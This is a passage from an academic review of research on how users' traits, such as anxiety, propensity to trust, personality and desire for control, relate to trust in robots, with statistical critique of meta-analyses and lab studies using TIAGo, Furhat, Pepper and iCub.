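*Evolving Trust in Robots* (Hancock, Kessler and colleagues, 2020) added newer studies to the first meta-analysis, from 2011. It kept the division into human, robot and contextual factors and found significant influences on trust in all three categories. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) reproduces the 2020 averages to check a computer simulation against them. The table compares these averages with the 2011 figures.

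| Factor | 2011 correlation with trust | 2020 correlation with trust, according to Kalluri |
|---|---|---|
| Human factors | 0.09 (7 studies, 727 people) | Ability: 0.27 (12 studies, 618 people). Characteristics: 0.22 (19 studies, 1,032 people) |
| Robot performance | 0.34 (5 studies, 607 people) | 0.60 (66 studies, 3,471 people) |
| Robot attributes, such as appearance | 0.03 (5 studies, 686 people) | 0.45 (24 studies, 1,277 people) |
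| Environment | 0.11 (4 studies, 645 people) | Team: 0.27 (8 studies, 483 people). Task: 0.17 (13 studies, 577 people) |

The intervals for the two human categories, 0.17 to 0.36 for ability and 0.14 to 0.30 for characteristics, both exclude zero. But these figures are second-hand, and Kalluri gives conflicting totals for the meta-analysis, with 69 studies and 7,769 people in one place and 142 studies and 7,458 people in another. The table's rows add up to the second pair, so 142 probably counts some studies more than once.

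If the figures are right, the update changes the conclusion about users from "little evidence" to a modest relation with trust, and it confirms that the robot's performance matters more. Human characteristics share about 5 per cent of their variation with trust, and robot performance shares 36 per cent. Each human figure is an average over a whole category, though. The correlation of 0.22 covers characteristics such as propensity to trust, so it does not show how much any single one matters and gives no estimate for risk propensity or desire for control.

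Other researchers' summaries include some of the human factors that the update found significant. *Between Fear and Trust* (2022), a paper on older adults and socially assistive robots, lists personality, culture, comfort with robots and expertise. It also lists two factors that were new in 2020, performance expectancy (how useful a person expects the robot to be) and satisfaction with the interaction. *Extended Interviews with Stroke Patients Over a Long-Term Rehabilitation* also gives satisfaction as an example.

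Satisfaction is an odd thing to count as a human factor because it depends largely on what the robot does, whereas people have a risk propensity before they first meet the robot. If a delivery robot arrives on time every day, its users will probably be both satisfied and trusting, and the correlation between the two will reflect the robot's reliability. Satisfaction and trust questionnaires may also measure much the same thing. Part of the increase in the influence of human factors since 2011 may therefore come from a broader definition of the category.

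*Human–Robot Interaction in Indoor Mobile Robotics* still ranks robot factors first, environmental factors second and human factors last, and attributes the ranking to Hancock and colleagues. The figures that Kalluri reproduces do not support ranking human factors below environmental ones, because the environmental correlations of 0.27 and 0.17 are about the same size as the human ones and their intervals overlap.

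Research on trust between people has far more data than research on trust in robots. *How and why humans trust* (Hancock, Kessler and colleagues, 2023) drew on 338 studies, while the 2020 update had at most 31 results for human factors in trust in robots.

### Pooled studies of vulnerability and robot behaviour

Later meta-analyses have mostly examined differences between robots, not between users. For example, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to a Credible and Socially Present Robot* (Xu, Chen and You, 2023) combined 44 effect sizes for trust, from 4,147 people, to study robots' social cues, the features that convey things like gender, personality or emotions.

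In *A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, McKenna, Ahmad and colleagues (2024) asked how people are vulnerable when they deal with a robot. They defined four situations: relying on a robot of uncertain competence, giving it personal information, playing a game with it for money, and being near a large, heavy robot. They searched for studies published between January 2011 and June 2020. Of the 85 articles that remained after screening, only 21 reported enough data to use.

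The 21 studies gave 36 effect sizes, with an average standardised difference of 0.36. After McKenna and colleagues removed four outliers, the average was 0.33 and the results agreed with one another much better. The averages for the four situations were:

| Situation | Average standardised difference |
|---|---|
| Relying on a robot of uncertain competence | 0.49 |
| Giving a robot personal information | 0.26 |
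| Playing a game for money | 0.26 |
| Being near a large, heavy robot | 0.13 |

McKenna and colleagues conclude that trust is easiest to build when the user's vulnerability concerns the robot's performance, and particularly hard to build when a robot asks for personal information or is large and heavy. Their test does not support this comparison, because the averages for the four situations do not differ reliably (p = 0.53, meaning that differences at least this large would arise by chance about half the time if the situations were the same). Only the average for performance is reliably above zero, but it comes from 15 effect sizes, whereas the average for large robots comes from three. With so few, an effect as large as 0.49 could easily go undetected.

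These averages also do not measure how vulnerability affects trust. Each effect size compares two versions of a robot or its behaviour, such as a robot that averts its gaze and one that doesn't. McKenna and colleagues then grouped the studies by the kind of vulnerability involved. One study, by Liang and Lee, did vary the level of risk in a card game, but the effect sizes McKenna and colleagues took from it compare different kinds of information given to the players. So the meta-analysis cannot show whether people trust a robot less when they have more to lose. It also counts software agents, drones and a driving simulator as robots.

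Three of the 36 effect sizes concern users' past experience. They come from Hafızoğlu and Sen's 2019 study of people who worked in teams with software agents. People with positive past experience trusted the agent 0.32 standard deviations more than people with negative experience. They also trusted it more than people with no experience, by 0.38 standard deviations at the third interaction and 0.52 at the fifth. These comparisons suggest that good experiences raise trust, but they don't show that experience in itself does. This fits Kraus's framework, in which familiarity can raise or lower trust.

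### Personality and attitudes

Esterwood, Essenmacher and colleagues (2021), in *A Meta-Analysis of Human Personality and Robot Acceptance in Human-Robot Interaction*, studied whether personality predicts how readily people accept robots. Acceptance is broader than trust, which the paper lists as one keyword among others such as anxiety, enjoyment and sociability. Someone may accept a robot because they enjoy its company and still not rely on it to bring the right medicine, so a pooled correlation between personality and acceptance cannot be used as an estimate of the correlation between personality and trust.

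*Influence of User Personality Traits and Attitudes on Interactions With Social Robots* (Kabacińska, Dosso and colleagues, 2025) reviews 56 studies in which people interacted directly with a social robot. The search for studies ended in November 2020. The studies measured such different outcomes that the researchers could not average the results, so they turned them into statements and grouped similar ones.

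Several of the outcomes are related to trust, though most do not measure trust itself. People with more negative attitudes towards robots preferred to keep them further away, and in one study of 30 people with the PR2 robot, they also felt less safe. People with such attitudes were also more likely to switch off Nao, a small humanoid, when it asked them not to. People with a more internal locus of control disclosed more in conversation with the humanoid Robovie-R2. Telling a robot something personal is a kind of risk-taking, so this is a rare sign that beliefs about control affect what people do with robots. However, it comes from one study of 155 people, who may simply have enjoyed talking.

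Kabacińska and colleagues rated the quality of each of the 56 studies on eight criteria, including sample size. They rated 35 studies low and eight high, and could not decide on the other 13. Among the studies that reported their number of participants, the range was 3 to 164, with an average of 46 and a median of 39.

### Small effects and small samples

The average study, with 46 people, can reliably detect only a fairly strong relation. Researchers usually call a correlation statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5 per cent of the time. They also usually want an 80 per cent probability of detecting a real relation. To calculate how many people this takes, they convert the correlation *r* into its inverse hyperbolic tangent, atanh *r*, which has a standard error of about 1/√(*N* − 3), where *N* is the number of participants.

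To meet both requirements, the converted value must be 2.80 standard errors from zero, 1.96 for the 5 per cent threshold plus 0.84 for the 80 per cent probability. Solving for *N* gives:

*N* = 3 + (2.80 / atanh *r*)²

For a correlation of 0.20, atanh *r* is 0.203, so *N* is about 194. For a correlation of 0.40, atanh *r* is 0.424, so *N* is about 47. The table also shows *N* for the pooled estimates, calculated with the same formula.

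| Correlation with trust | Source of the figure | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | Human factors, 2011 | About 970 |
| 0.20 | Example | About 194 |
| 0.22 | Human characteristics, 2020 | About 160 |
| 0.27 | Human ability, 2020 | About 106 |
| 0.40 | Example | About 47 |
| 0.60 | Robot performance, 2020 | About 20 |

None of the studies that Kabacińska and colleagues reviewed had as many as 194 participants. If the true correlation is 0.20, a study of 46 people has only about a 26 per cent chance of detecting it. Most such studies would miss it, and anyone who counted up their results would conclude that the characteristic did not matter. By contrast, 20 people are enough to detect a correlation as strong as the one for robot performance. This may partly explain why researchers know more about how robots affect trust than about how users do.

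Small studies can also overestimate correlations. In a study of 46 people, a correlation must reach about 0.29 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation is 0.20, any significant positive result will therefore be too high by about 45% or more. If researchers publish significant results more readily than nonsignificant ones, the published correlations will be too high on average, and so will a meta-analysis based on them. This could explain some of the rise from 0.09 in 2011 to more than 0.20 in 2020.

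Comparing how strongly user and robot characteristics correlate with trust is not entirely fair either. Researchers can make a robot fail constantly in one condition and never in another, which makes a large difference in trust likely. They cannot vary a volunteer's caution in this way, so they rely on whatever differences exist among the people who agree to take part, who probably include few of those most afraid of robots. Removing outliers, as Miller and colleagues did with two, narrows these differences further and tends to weaken the correlation.

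None of the correlations pooled in 2011 measured risk propensity, control or state anxiety, so "little evidence" meant no evidence for these characteristics. For human factors as a group, it meant a small average from a few conflicting studies. The 2020 figures suggest that the average is modest but not negligible, though they do not show how much any particular characteristic matters.

Modest effects can add up. If five user characteristics were uncorrelated and each correlated at 0.20 with trust, together they would explain 20 per cent of the variation in trust, as much as a single characteristic correlated at about 0.45 would. The actual total would be smaller because the characteristics overlap. For example, people with a high propensity to trust also tend to be less anxious about a robot.

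A characteristic's effect on what people do is probably harder to detect than its effect on what they say. Patton's average correlation between trust and dependence, from studies of automation, is 0.15. If a characteristic correlates at 0.22 with trust and affects reliance only through trust, its correlation with reliance is 0.22 × 0.15, or about 0.03. A study would need more than 7,000 people to detect that. The effect of risk propensity might be easier to detect, because it could influence risk-taking directly.

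Detecting moderation also requires large samples. Suppose locus of control correlates with trust at 0.30 among people who have a stop button and at 0.10 among people who do not. Researchers would need about 362 people in each group, or 724 in total, to have an 80 per cent probability of detecting this difference. That is more than four times the size of the largest study that Kabacińska and colleagues reviewed.

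## Studies that measure people's traits before they meet a robot

To find out how much each trait matters, researchers measure several traits in the same people, introduce them to a robot, and check which scores go with higher trust. Because the researchers do not change the traits, they can learn who trusts a robot more, but not necessarily why.

### Anxiety at a first meeting

Miller and colleagues showed volunteers a short demonstration of what the robot TIAGo could do, interviewed them, and gave them questionnaires about their propensity to trust automated technology, negative attitudes toward robots, state anxiety and initial learned trust. TIAGo then approached each volunteer twice, and the volunteers rated their trust again after each approach. The table gives the correlations for the 28 people in the analysis.

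| Score before the robot approached | Initial learned trust | Trust after the first approach | Trust after the second approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| State anxiety | −0.59 | −0.36 | −0.31 |
| Propensity to trust | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Negative attitudes toward robots | −0.47 | −0.58 | −0.57 |

These figures are imprecise because so few people took part. The 95 per cent interval for the correlation of −0.59 runs from −0.79 to −0.28, so the true relation could be very strong or fairly weak. The correlations between anxiety and trust were almost the same after the first approach (−0.36) and the second (−0.31), although Miller and colleagues describe only the first as significant. They used one-sided tests, which look for a relation only in the predicted direction and so halve the p-value. Neither correlation is significant on a two-sided test.

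The affect-as-information model predicts that anxiety matters less as people get to know a robot, and the fall from −0.59 to −0.31 fits that prediction. Chance alone would rarely produce such a large fall, with a p-value of about 0.03 in a test that accounts for the same people giving all the ratings. Their first and last trust ratings correlate at 0.72, which removes much of the chance variation from the comparison. The test can therefore detect the fall even though the interval for −0.31, which runs from −0.61 to 0.07, overlaps widely with the other one.

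The timing is a more serious problem. The volunteers rated their anxiety only once, alongside their initial trust. Somebody in a bad mood at that point may have marked the robot down and reported feeling tense for the same reason. By the second approach, the anxiety score was out of date, because some people had probably calmed down and others may have become more nervous as the robot rolled towards them. Most of the weakening in the correlation, from −0.59 to −0.36, came between the initial trust rating and the next one. If the researchers had asked about anxiety again after each approach, the correlation might have stayed where it was. They list this among the study's limitations.

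Miller and colleagues describe the mediation through anxiety as "full". This is a technical term. It means that what remained of the relation between propensity and initial trust after they allowed for anxiety was not statistically significant, and with 28 people quite a lot can remain without being significant. The correlations let us work out how much. Propensity correlates at −0.42 with anxiety and at 0.42 with trust, and anxiety correlates at −0.59 with trust. Among people with the same propensity, the effect of anxiety on trust, in standard deviations, is:

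(−0.59 + 0.42 × 0.42) / (1 − 0.42²) = −0.50

Multiplying this by the −0.42 between propensity and anxiety gives 0.21, so about half of the 0.42 correlation runs through anxiety.

Propensity correlates as strongly with anxiety as with trust, so the answer is also a half for the opposite order, in which trusting the robot keeps people calm. The data therefore fit both orders equally well.

Negative attitudes showed a different pattern from anxiety. Their correlation with trust did not fade over the two approaches, and their correlation with anxiety was 0.01, so people who disliked robots were no more anxious than the rest. Miller and colleagues suggest that these attitudes reflect a considered judgement of robots rather than a passing feeling. This result does not fit the idea that a user's dispositions matter most at the start, though a sceptic would not have learned much from two short approaches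 about whether TIAGo could do housework. The correlation between propensity to trust and trust in the robot fits that idea better, since it fell from 0.42 to 0.20, but the fall could easily be chance (p is about 0.12).

None of these scores reliably predicted how close people let the robot come. The correlations with stopping distance on the first and second approaches were 0.10 and −0.19 for propensity, 0.08 and −0.01 for anxiety, and 0.20 and 0.30 for negative attitudes. Distance had no reliable relation with trust either. This may be partly because distance was a noisy measure. On the first approach, people stopped the robot at 0.47 metres on average when it stood tall and at 0.23 metres when it stood short, which could have obscured any effect of their traits. An operator also had to halt the robot, which moved at up to 1 metre per second, after hearing the word "stop". If the operator's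 reaction time varied by a tenth of a second, the distance could vary by up to 10 centimetres, and its standard deviation on the second approach was only 14 centimetres. Miller and colleagues cite an experiment by Babel and colleagues that did find a strong negative correlation between distance and initial trust.

The study also says little about people who are frightened of robots, since the average anxiety score was only 2.98 out of 7.

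### Propensity to trust and dislike of robots

Lim, Lopes and colleagues (2023), in *We are all Individuals*, used a larger sample, which gives more precise figures. They recruited 202 people online and showed them two videos, each about 90 seconds long, of a customer ordering coffee from a robot barista. The barista was a Furhat, a social robot that talks with people. It had an "extrovert" manner in one video, with a louder, higher and faster voice and more enthusiastic phrases, and an "introvert" manner in the other. The viewers rated their trust in each version on the same seven statements that Miller and colleagues used.

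Propensity to trust correlated at 0.48 with trust in both the extrovert and introvert versions of the robot. Negative attitudes toward robots correlated at −0.55 with trust in the extrovert version and −0.58 with trust in the introvert one. A correlation of 0.48 is strong for this field, but it still predicts individuals' trust imprecisely. If we pick two viewers at random, the one with the higher propensity to trust will also give the robot the higher trust rating about 66 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

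*Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* seems to contradict this. In that 2026 study, 29 people solved a detective puzzle with Misty II, a mobile social robot that ran without a human operator. One group's robot offered encouragement and help unasked, while the other's mostly answered questions. Before the session, participants completed the NARS questionnaire on negative attitudes toward robots and another on how much they enjoy effortful thinking. Neither score correlated reliably with trust afterwards. The strongest correlation was −0.33, and the researchers concluded that the interaction mattered more than people's predispositions.

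Their main statistical model supports the opposite conclusion. It covers the 24 people whose speech the robot could mostly understand and adjusts for which version of the robot each person met. In this model, people with more negative attitudes trusted the robot less, by 7.4 points on a 100-point scale (p = 0.016), presumably for each standard deviation of the attitude score. Trust differed by about 16 points between the two versions, and a simple correlation doesn't adjust for that difference, which can hide a smaller effect of attitudes. But the researchers added the attitude score to the model after checking that it improved the fit, so the result needs repeating with new participants. People's prior experience with robots did not improve the fit.

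This study does not show that attitudes are irrelevant, because with fewer than 30 people, the confidence interval around its correlation of −0.33 runs from about −0.6 to just above zero. But a study of this size would have had a more than 80% chance of detecting a correlation as strong as the −0.55 that Lim and colleagues found, so the relation was probably weaker with Misty II. That would make sense, because someone who has watched a robot barista for 90 seconds has little to go on except their general opinion of robots, while someone who has spent 15 minutes with a robot knows whether it understands them.

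In *Decision-making with a Humanoid Robot Partner* (2021), Elson, Merino and Derrick studied about 100 students at an American university. The students imagined being stranded in a desert and ranked a few items by their usefulness for survival. The humanoid robot Pepper then gave its own ranking, which was the one survival experts recommend, though the students weren't told this. The researchers measured propensity to trust other people, not machines, with statements such as "Other people are out to get as much as they can for themselves." The correlation between this propensity and trust in Pepper was only 0.17.

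| Study and robot | What the trait questionnaire asked about | When people answered it | Correlation with trust (95 per cent interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lim and colleagues, video of a Furhat | Trusting robots | Same sitting | 0.48 (0.36 to 0.58) |
| Miller and colleagues, TIAGo | Trusting automated technology | Same sitting | 0.42 (0.06 to 0.69) |
| Elson and colleagues, Pepper | Trusting people | An earlier day | 0.17 (−0.03 to 0.36) |
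| Lim and colleagues, video of an extrovert Furhat | Disliking robots | Same sitting | −0.55 (−0.64 to −0.45) |
| Miller and colleagues, TIAGo | Disliking robots | Same sitting | −0.47 (−0.72 to −0.12) |

In the first three rows, the correlation is higher the closer the trait questionnaire comes to asking about trust in robots. The difference between 0.48 and 0.17 is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.005). General trust in robots may really predict trust in a particular robot better than trust in neighbours does, or the two robot questionnaires may simply ask similar questions.

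### Why similar questionnaires correlate

Lim and colleagues took a questionnaire about technology and replaced the word "technology" with "robot". They explain that, according to Jessup and colleagues, fitting this questionnaire to the situation makes it more reliable and better at predicting trust. But it also means that people say how far they trust robots and, a few minutes later, respond to the statement "I trust the robot." The two scores will agree if people answer consistently, so we learn little from their agreement about where trust comes from.

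Some evidence suggests that the new wording made a difference. Propensity to trust correlated with negative attitudes toward robots at −0.12 in Miller and colleagues' study, which asked about automated technology, and at −0.58 in Lim and colleagues' study, which asked about robots. This gap, too, is larger than chance would normally produce, though the studies also differ in language and participants. With the new wording, the two trait questionnaires seem to measure much the same thing. Negative attitudes alone account for about 31 per cent of the variation in trust in the extrovert barista, and adding propensity to trust raises this only to 34 per cent.

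Questionnaires on negative attitudes also overlap with trust questionnaires. The NARS includes the statement "I feel that if I depend on robots too much, something bad might happen", and the trust questionnaire that Lim and colleagues used includes "Using the robot will lead to dangerous and harmful consequences." Lim and colleagues also added a statement to the NARS about feeling uneasy at having to order a drink from robots, then showed people a robot taking a drink order. Robert, Alahmad and colleagues (2020), in *A Review of Personality in Human-Robot Interactions*, left out studies that measured only negative attitudes, partly because they thought a negative correlation between such attitudes and any measure of human–robot interaction would be unsurprising.

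Scores can also correlate when the questions have nothing in common. Some people avoid the ends of any scale, some give high ratings to everything, and some are tired or annoyed on the day. If such differences accounted for 20 per cent of the variation in both a trait score and a trust score, the two scores would correlate at √0.20 × √0.20 = 0.20 even if the trait had no relation to trust. That is more than the correlation that Elson and colleagues found.

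Researchers have some ways of reducing the problem. Four of the seven trust statements that Lim and colleagues used are negative, such as "I am suspicious of the robot", so a person who agrees with everything gets a middling score. Negative statements do not help with mood or overlapping questions. Elson and colleagues had the students complete the trait questionnaires on a different day, which should remove the effect of a passing mood but not of a lasting habit.

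Every questionnaire is also imprecise, which has the opposite effect and makes correlations smaller. The usual correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two questionnaires' internal consistencies. In Miller and colleagues' study, these were 0.67 for negative attitudes and 0.85 for initial trust, so the corrected correlation is −0.47 / √(0.67 × 0.85), or about −0.62. The correction assumes that all error is random. If similar wording or the respondent's mood affects both scores, the correction enlarges that effect along with the real relation. Nobody knows which error is larger here, so the true correlation could be weaker or stronger than −0.47.

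### Personality and preferences

Most research on personality and robots uses the Big Five traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to be anxious and easily upset). Robert and colleagues reviewed 84 studies from a December 2017 search, and more than 89 per cent of the articles used at least one of these traits. About a quarter of them measured trust or confidence in the robot. The median study had 36 participants, enough to reliably detect only correlations of about 0.45 or more, and personality effects are rarely that large.

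Researchers have studied extraversion more than any other trait because they expect sociable people to get on better with robots. Robert and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Haring and colleagues in which extraverts trusted a robot more. Later studies with larger samples do not support this. In Elson and colleagues' study, the correlation between extraversion and trust in Pepper was −0.04. Lim and colleagues report no clear relation either. They also found no sign that people trust a robot more when its personality is like their own. Introverts and extraverts both preferred the extraverted robot barista.

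Agreeableness has slightly better support as a predictor of trust. Lim and colleagues found that it correlated at 0.21 with trust in the extrovert barista, but they found no such relation for the introvert one. Its correlation with trust in Pepper was 0.04. Given the sample sizes, both figures are compatible with a true correlation of 0.1 or 0.2. But agreeable people may just give politer answers on a questionnaire about a robot.

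Rossi, Dautenhahn and colleagues (2018), in *The impact of peoples’ personal dispositions and personalities on their trust*, asked people to make a choice instead of giving a rating. Participants recruited online read an interactive story in which they lived with a household robot called Jace. Jace did ten jobs, making harmless mistakes in some versions, such as bringing an orange when asked for coffee, and dangerous ones in others, such as putting a phone in the toaster. Then a fire broke out in the kitchen. Participants could let Jace deal with it, deal with it themselves, put it out together, or leave with Jace and call the fire brigade.

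Rossi and colleagues analysed data from 154 people and conclude that agreeable people, conscientious people and people who believe that others are kind were more inclined to trust Jace in the fire. The evidence is weak, partly because they ran nine tests, covering five personality traits and four aspects of trust in other people. Even if none of these characteristics mattered, there would be up to a 37 per cent chance of at least one false positive. A common correction would require a p-value below about 0.006, but the three results have p-values of 0.014, 0.022 and about 0.04. (The paper gives the last as 0.42, but the accompanying test statistic implies 0.04, so this is probably a misprint.) For the two personality traits, the test also compared all four choices at once, so it shows only that average scores differed somewhere among the groups, not that the people who left the fire to Jace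 scored highest.

The strongest personality result is for openness, but its direction is unclear. Elson and colleagues found a correlation of −0.28 between openness and trust in Pepper. They conclude in their results section that more open people trusted the robot less, but say the opposite in their abstract. The personality questionnaire ran from 1 for "strongly agree" to 5 for "strongly disagree", so high scores would mean low openness unless someone reversed them. A mistake at that step would explain the contradiction. The result isn't reliable evidence in either direction until another study repeats it.

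Trust was more closely related to personal preference than to personality, at least for the barista. Of the 202 viewers, 130 preferred the extrovert robot and 125 trusted it more, and the two choices correlated at 0.74. It is hard to say whether people trusted the robot because they liked it, since they made the two choices one after the other and most gave the robot's voice as the reason for both. Some did separate the two choices, as 14 per cent mentioned competence when explaining which robot they trusted, but only 3 per cent when explaining which they preferred.

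### Desire for control and following a robot's answers

People with a strong desire for control may dislike handing decisions to a robot, and so be less willing to change their minds when it disagrees with them. Gaudiello and colleagues tested this with the child-sized humanoid robot iCub. Volunteers completed the Desirability of Control Scale online at least a week before they met the robot. In the laboratory, an experimenter asked them which of two bottles was heavier, which of two sounds was higher and which colour dominated a picture. The experimenter also asked three questions of judgement, such as whether a swimming cap or flip-flops matter more at a swimming pool. After each answer, the experimenter asked iCub the same question and let the volunteer change their answer.

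A hidden operator chose iCub's answers so that the robot always contradicted the volunteer, except where the right answer was obvious. The study measured trust by how often volunteers switched to the robot's answer when the two disagreed. On average, they switched in 32 per cent of disagreements about weights, sounds and colours and in 20 per cent of disagreements about questions of judgement.

Desire for control did not predict switching on either type of question. Among the 51 people who completed the scale correctly, its correlation with switching was −0.09 for the factual questions (interval about −0.35 to 0.19) and 0.14 for the questions of judgement (about −0.14 to 0.40). A strong negative effect is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is possible, especially on the factual questions. An effect on the questions of judgement would have been hard to detect, because there were only three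 such questions and nearly half of the volunteers never switched.

Negative attitudes toward the social influence of robots did not predict switching either (the correlation was 0.13 for both kinds of question), whereas the studies that used trust ratings found correlations of about −0.5. Gaudiello and colleagues' design may explain the difference. They measured the attitude at least a week earlier and compared it with people's behavior instead of another questionnaire, which removes most of the overlap between the two measures. Another possibility is that people's attitudes affect what they say about a robot much more than whether they take its advice.

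Switching can also depend on things other than trust in the robot. One volunteer kept her own answers about the sounds because she was a musician and trusted her ear more than the robot's, which fits Lee and Moray's theory of self-confidence. A volunteer who could not hear any difference between two sounds might also accept iCub's answer without trusting it much, because a wrong answer had no consequences.

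Gaudiello and colleagues did find one relation with desire for control. People who wanted more control over their lives had less negative attitudes toward the social influence of robots (a correlation of −0.44), which is the opposite of what one might expect. Perhaps they assume they would stay in charge. If so, they might trust a robot less only when it takes control away from them, which iCub never did.

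### The missing evidence on risk propensity

Risk propensity is an obvious trait to include in this kind of study, but Miller, Gaudiello, Lim, Elson, Rossi and their colleagues did not measure it, and neither did the researchers who used Misty II. Their studies therefore do not show whether people who like risks trust robots more or rely on them more.

One reason may be that the studies involved little risk. The people who watched the barista would not drink the coffee, and those who chose how to deal with the kitchen fire were sitting at a computer. Elson and colleagues came closest to creating a real risk. They told the students that they would lose their course credit if they scored 75 per cent or less on the desert task, and checked that the students had understood this, although everyone received the credit in the end.

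The studies also show why risk propensity may be hard to use as a predictor. It should increase reliance on a robot only when that is the riskier option. In the kitchen fire, a reckless person might leave the fire to Jace or try to fight it alone, while the cautious choice is to leave the house and call the fire brigade. In the desert task, a cautious student who wants to keep the course credit should follow Pepper if its ranking seems better than their own and ignore it if it doesn't. A researcher who averaged over situations like these could find no relation between risk propensity and reliance, even if most people's decisions were affected by it.

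A clearer test would have people choose between a slow, safe option and a robot that usually works but sometimes fails badly. Researchers would measure people's risk propensity on an earlier day and ask how much they trust the robot before they choose. The results would show whether risk propensity affects only people's choices or also their trust.

### From correlation to cause

When people answer a trait questionnaire days before meeting a robot, their trust in that robot cannot have influenced their answers, but some other factor may have influenced both.

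Experience with technology probably affects both people's propensity to trust automation and their trust in a particular robot. Seven of Miller and colleagues' 28 volunteers owned a robot vacuum cleaner. An owner whose vacuum works well may come to trust automated technology more in general, and may also know enough about robots to see that TIAGo is unlikely to run them over. Propensity and trust would then rise together, although neither affected the other. A robot's appearance can link anxiety and trust in the same way. Volunteers who found TIAGo more uncanny were more anxious (correlation 0.41) and trusted it less (−0.63). Among people who found it equally uncanny, the correlation between anxiety and initial trust shrinks from −0.59 to −0.47, so part of the apparent effect of anxiety may come from how the robot looked to them.

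A correlation between a trait and trust can be useful for prediction even if the trait doesn't cause the trust. For example, a hospital could use a propensity-to-trust questionnaire to predict which patients will need a longer introduction to a delivery robot. It would make many mistakes, but fewer than if it guessed. Advice on changing people's trust requires evidence about causes. Miller and colleagues recommend giving people with negative attitudes more information about a robot's advantages, and minimising anxiety before the first meeting. Both suggestions are sensible, but they assume that attitudes and anxiety cause low trust. If a bad experience with an earlier machine caused both the dislike and the distrust, a leaflet about the robot's advantages may improve the person's questionnaire score without changing their trust.

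Researchers can randomly decide who gets a stop button, who has more to lose and who is put in a bad mood, and then see whether trust changes, but they cannot randomly assign people a high propensity to trust or a strong desire for control.

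## Experiments on control and felt safety

To learn whether control over a robot raises trust or only makes trust less necessary, researchers need to measure both how people rate the robot and what they let it do. If a stop button raises trust, people who have one should rate the robot more highly, but if it only makes trust less necessary, they should let the robot do more without rating it any differently. Most experiments so far have measured only ratings, and several changed something else along with control.

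### A quiz game that took control away

In *Do you feel safe with your robot?*, Akalin, Kristoffersson and Loutfi (2022) took control away from people. They recruited 27 adults aged 20 to 37, mostly students, 18 of whom had never seen a real robot. Each person sat alone in a room with Pepper, a humanoid robot 1.2 metres tall with a tablet on its chest, and played a general-knowledge quiz. An experimenter behind one-way glass secretly handled the speech recognition. The robot's behaviour changed after every four questions, and the person filled in questionnaires about each phase as it ended.

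In the ordinary phase, Pepper only said whether each answer was correct. In the rude phase, it belittled every answer, including the right ones ("This was an easy one"). In the erratic phase, it announced an error, went to sleep for 30 seconds, drove towards the person while sounding an alarm, and opened and closed its hands twice before carrying on. In the pressure phase, which targeted the sense of control, it came within about 0.6 metres of the person, put arithmetic problems on its tablet and demanded an answer every 1.5 seconds. In the malfunction phase, which targeted trust, it stopped responding for 30 seconds at a time and marked correct answers as wrong.

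| Phase | Comfort (1–7) | Felt safety (1–5) | Sense of control (1–8) | Trust (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.02 | 3.70 | 5.30 | 85.6 |
| Rude | 3.99 | 3.34 | 4.25 | 69.8 |
| Erratic | 4.55 | 3.54 | 5.10 | 74.0 |
| Pressure | 3.56 | 2.97 | 2.82 | 68.0 |
| Malfunction | 3.41 | 2.90 | 3.98 | 43.0 |

As the researchers intended, people felt least in control under pressure and trusted the robot Pepper least when it malfunctioned. Trust was also about 18 points lower under pressure than in the ordinary phase, which suggests that people trust a robot less when they lose control.

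The other phases make that harder to believe. If trust depended mainly on the sense of control, it should have fallen most under pressure. Pressure lowered the sense of control by 2.5 points and rudeness by only 1.1, yet rudeness lowered trust in Pepper by 16 points, almost as much as pressure did. The malfunctions lowered the sense of control by 1.3 points and trust by 43. People seem to have judged Pepper mostly by whether it worked, and to have lost a similar amount of trust in it whether it pressured them or was rude.

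The trust questionnaire, the Trust Perception Scale-HRI, may have contributed to this pattern. It is mostly about how well the robot works, so a bossy robot can still score well. The sense-of-control questionnaire has only three questions, and one is about how much stress the person felt, so stress could have lowered the score without anybody feeling less in control. There was some real loss of control, though. One woman said she felt trapped when Pepper came closer, because she had to stay seated and could not back away. Closeness alone was probably not enough to lower the sense of control, since Pepper came just as near in the erratic phase and the sense of control hardly changed.

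The ordinary phase always came first, so some of the later decline may also be due to boredom or fatigue. For 13 of the 27 people, the pressure phase came straight after the malfunctions, followed by the rude phase. The malfunctions may have caused some of the loss of trust measured in those two phases, although average ratings did not differ reliably between the two phase orders.

Akalin and colleagues then checked whether the ratings moved together, using a repeated-measures correlation. This method compares each rating with the same person's other ratings, so it is unaffected by some people giving high scores to everything. Felt safety correlated at 0.78 with comfort, 0.72 with sense of control and 0.67 with trust. These correlations are strong, but the felt safety questionnaire overlaps somewhat with the other three. In it, people rate themselves from "lack in control" to "in control"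 and from "uncomfortable" to "comfortable", and rate the robot from "unreliable" to "reliable".

Even without the overlap, the correlations would not show that control affects trust. Pepper behaved well in one phase and badly in the others, so anything its behaviour affected would rise and fall together. To isolate the effect of control, researchers would need a robot that behaves identically for everyone but that only some people can stop.

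The volunteers also wore a wristband that recorded heartbeats and the electrical conductance of the skin, which rises with sweating. The researchers discarded the recordings of 11 people because the signal was poor. For the other 16, they labelled each phase as high or low in felt safety compared with that person's own average, then trained two standard classification programs to predict the label from the wristband data. The programs were right 79 and 70 per cent of the time. With facial expressions from video instead, they were right 56 and 57 per cent of the time, not much better than guessing.

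The wristband results are probably less useful than they look. Average heart rate was highest at the start of the game, when people also felt safest, and fell as the game went on. A program could therefore do well by treating a fast pulse as a sign of feeling safe, which is unlikely to hold elsewhere. Each data point also summarised at least a minute of recording, and a new one began every ten seconds, so neighbouring points were nearly the same. If the researchers picked the test data at random, the programs were tested on data very similar to their training data. The signals were also matched only to felt safety, so they don't show whether control affects trust.

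Whatever Pepper did, people who scored higher on neuroticism tended to feel less in control (a correlation of −0.74) and less safe (−0.56), perhaps partly because the control questionnaire asks about stress. Men felt safer and more in control than women on average, but their trust was not reliably higher. The sample of ten men and 17 women may have been too small to show a real difference in trust, or people may be able to feel less in control of a robot without trusting it less.

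### A robot that asks permission

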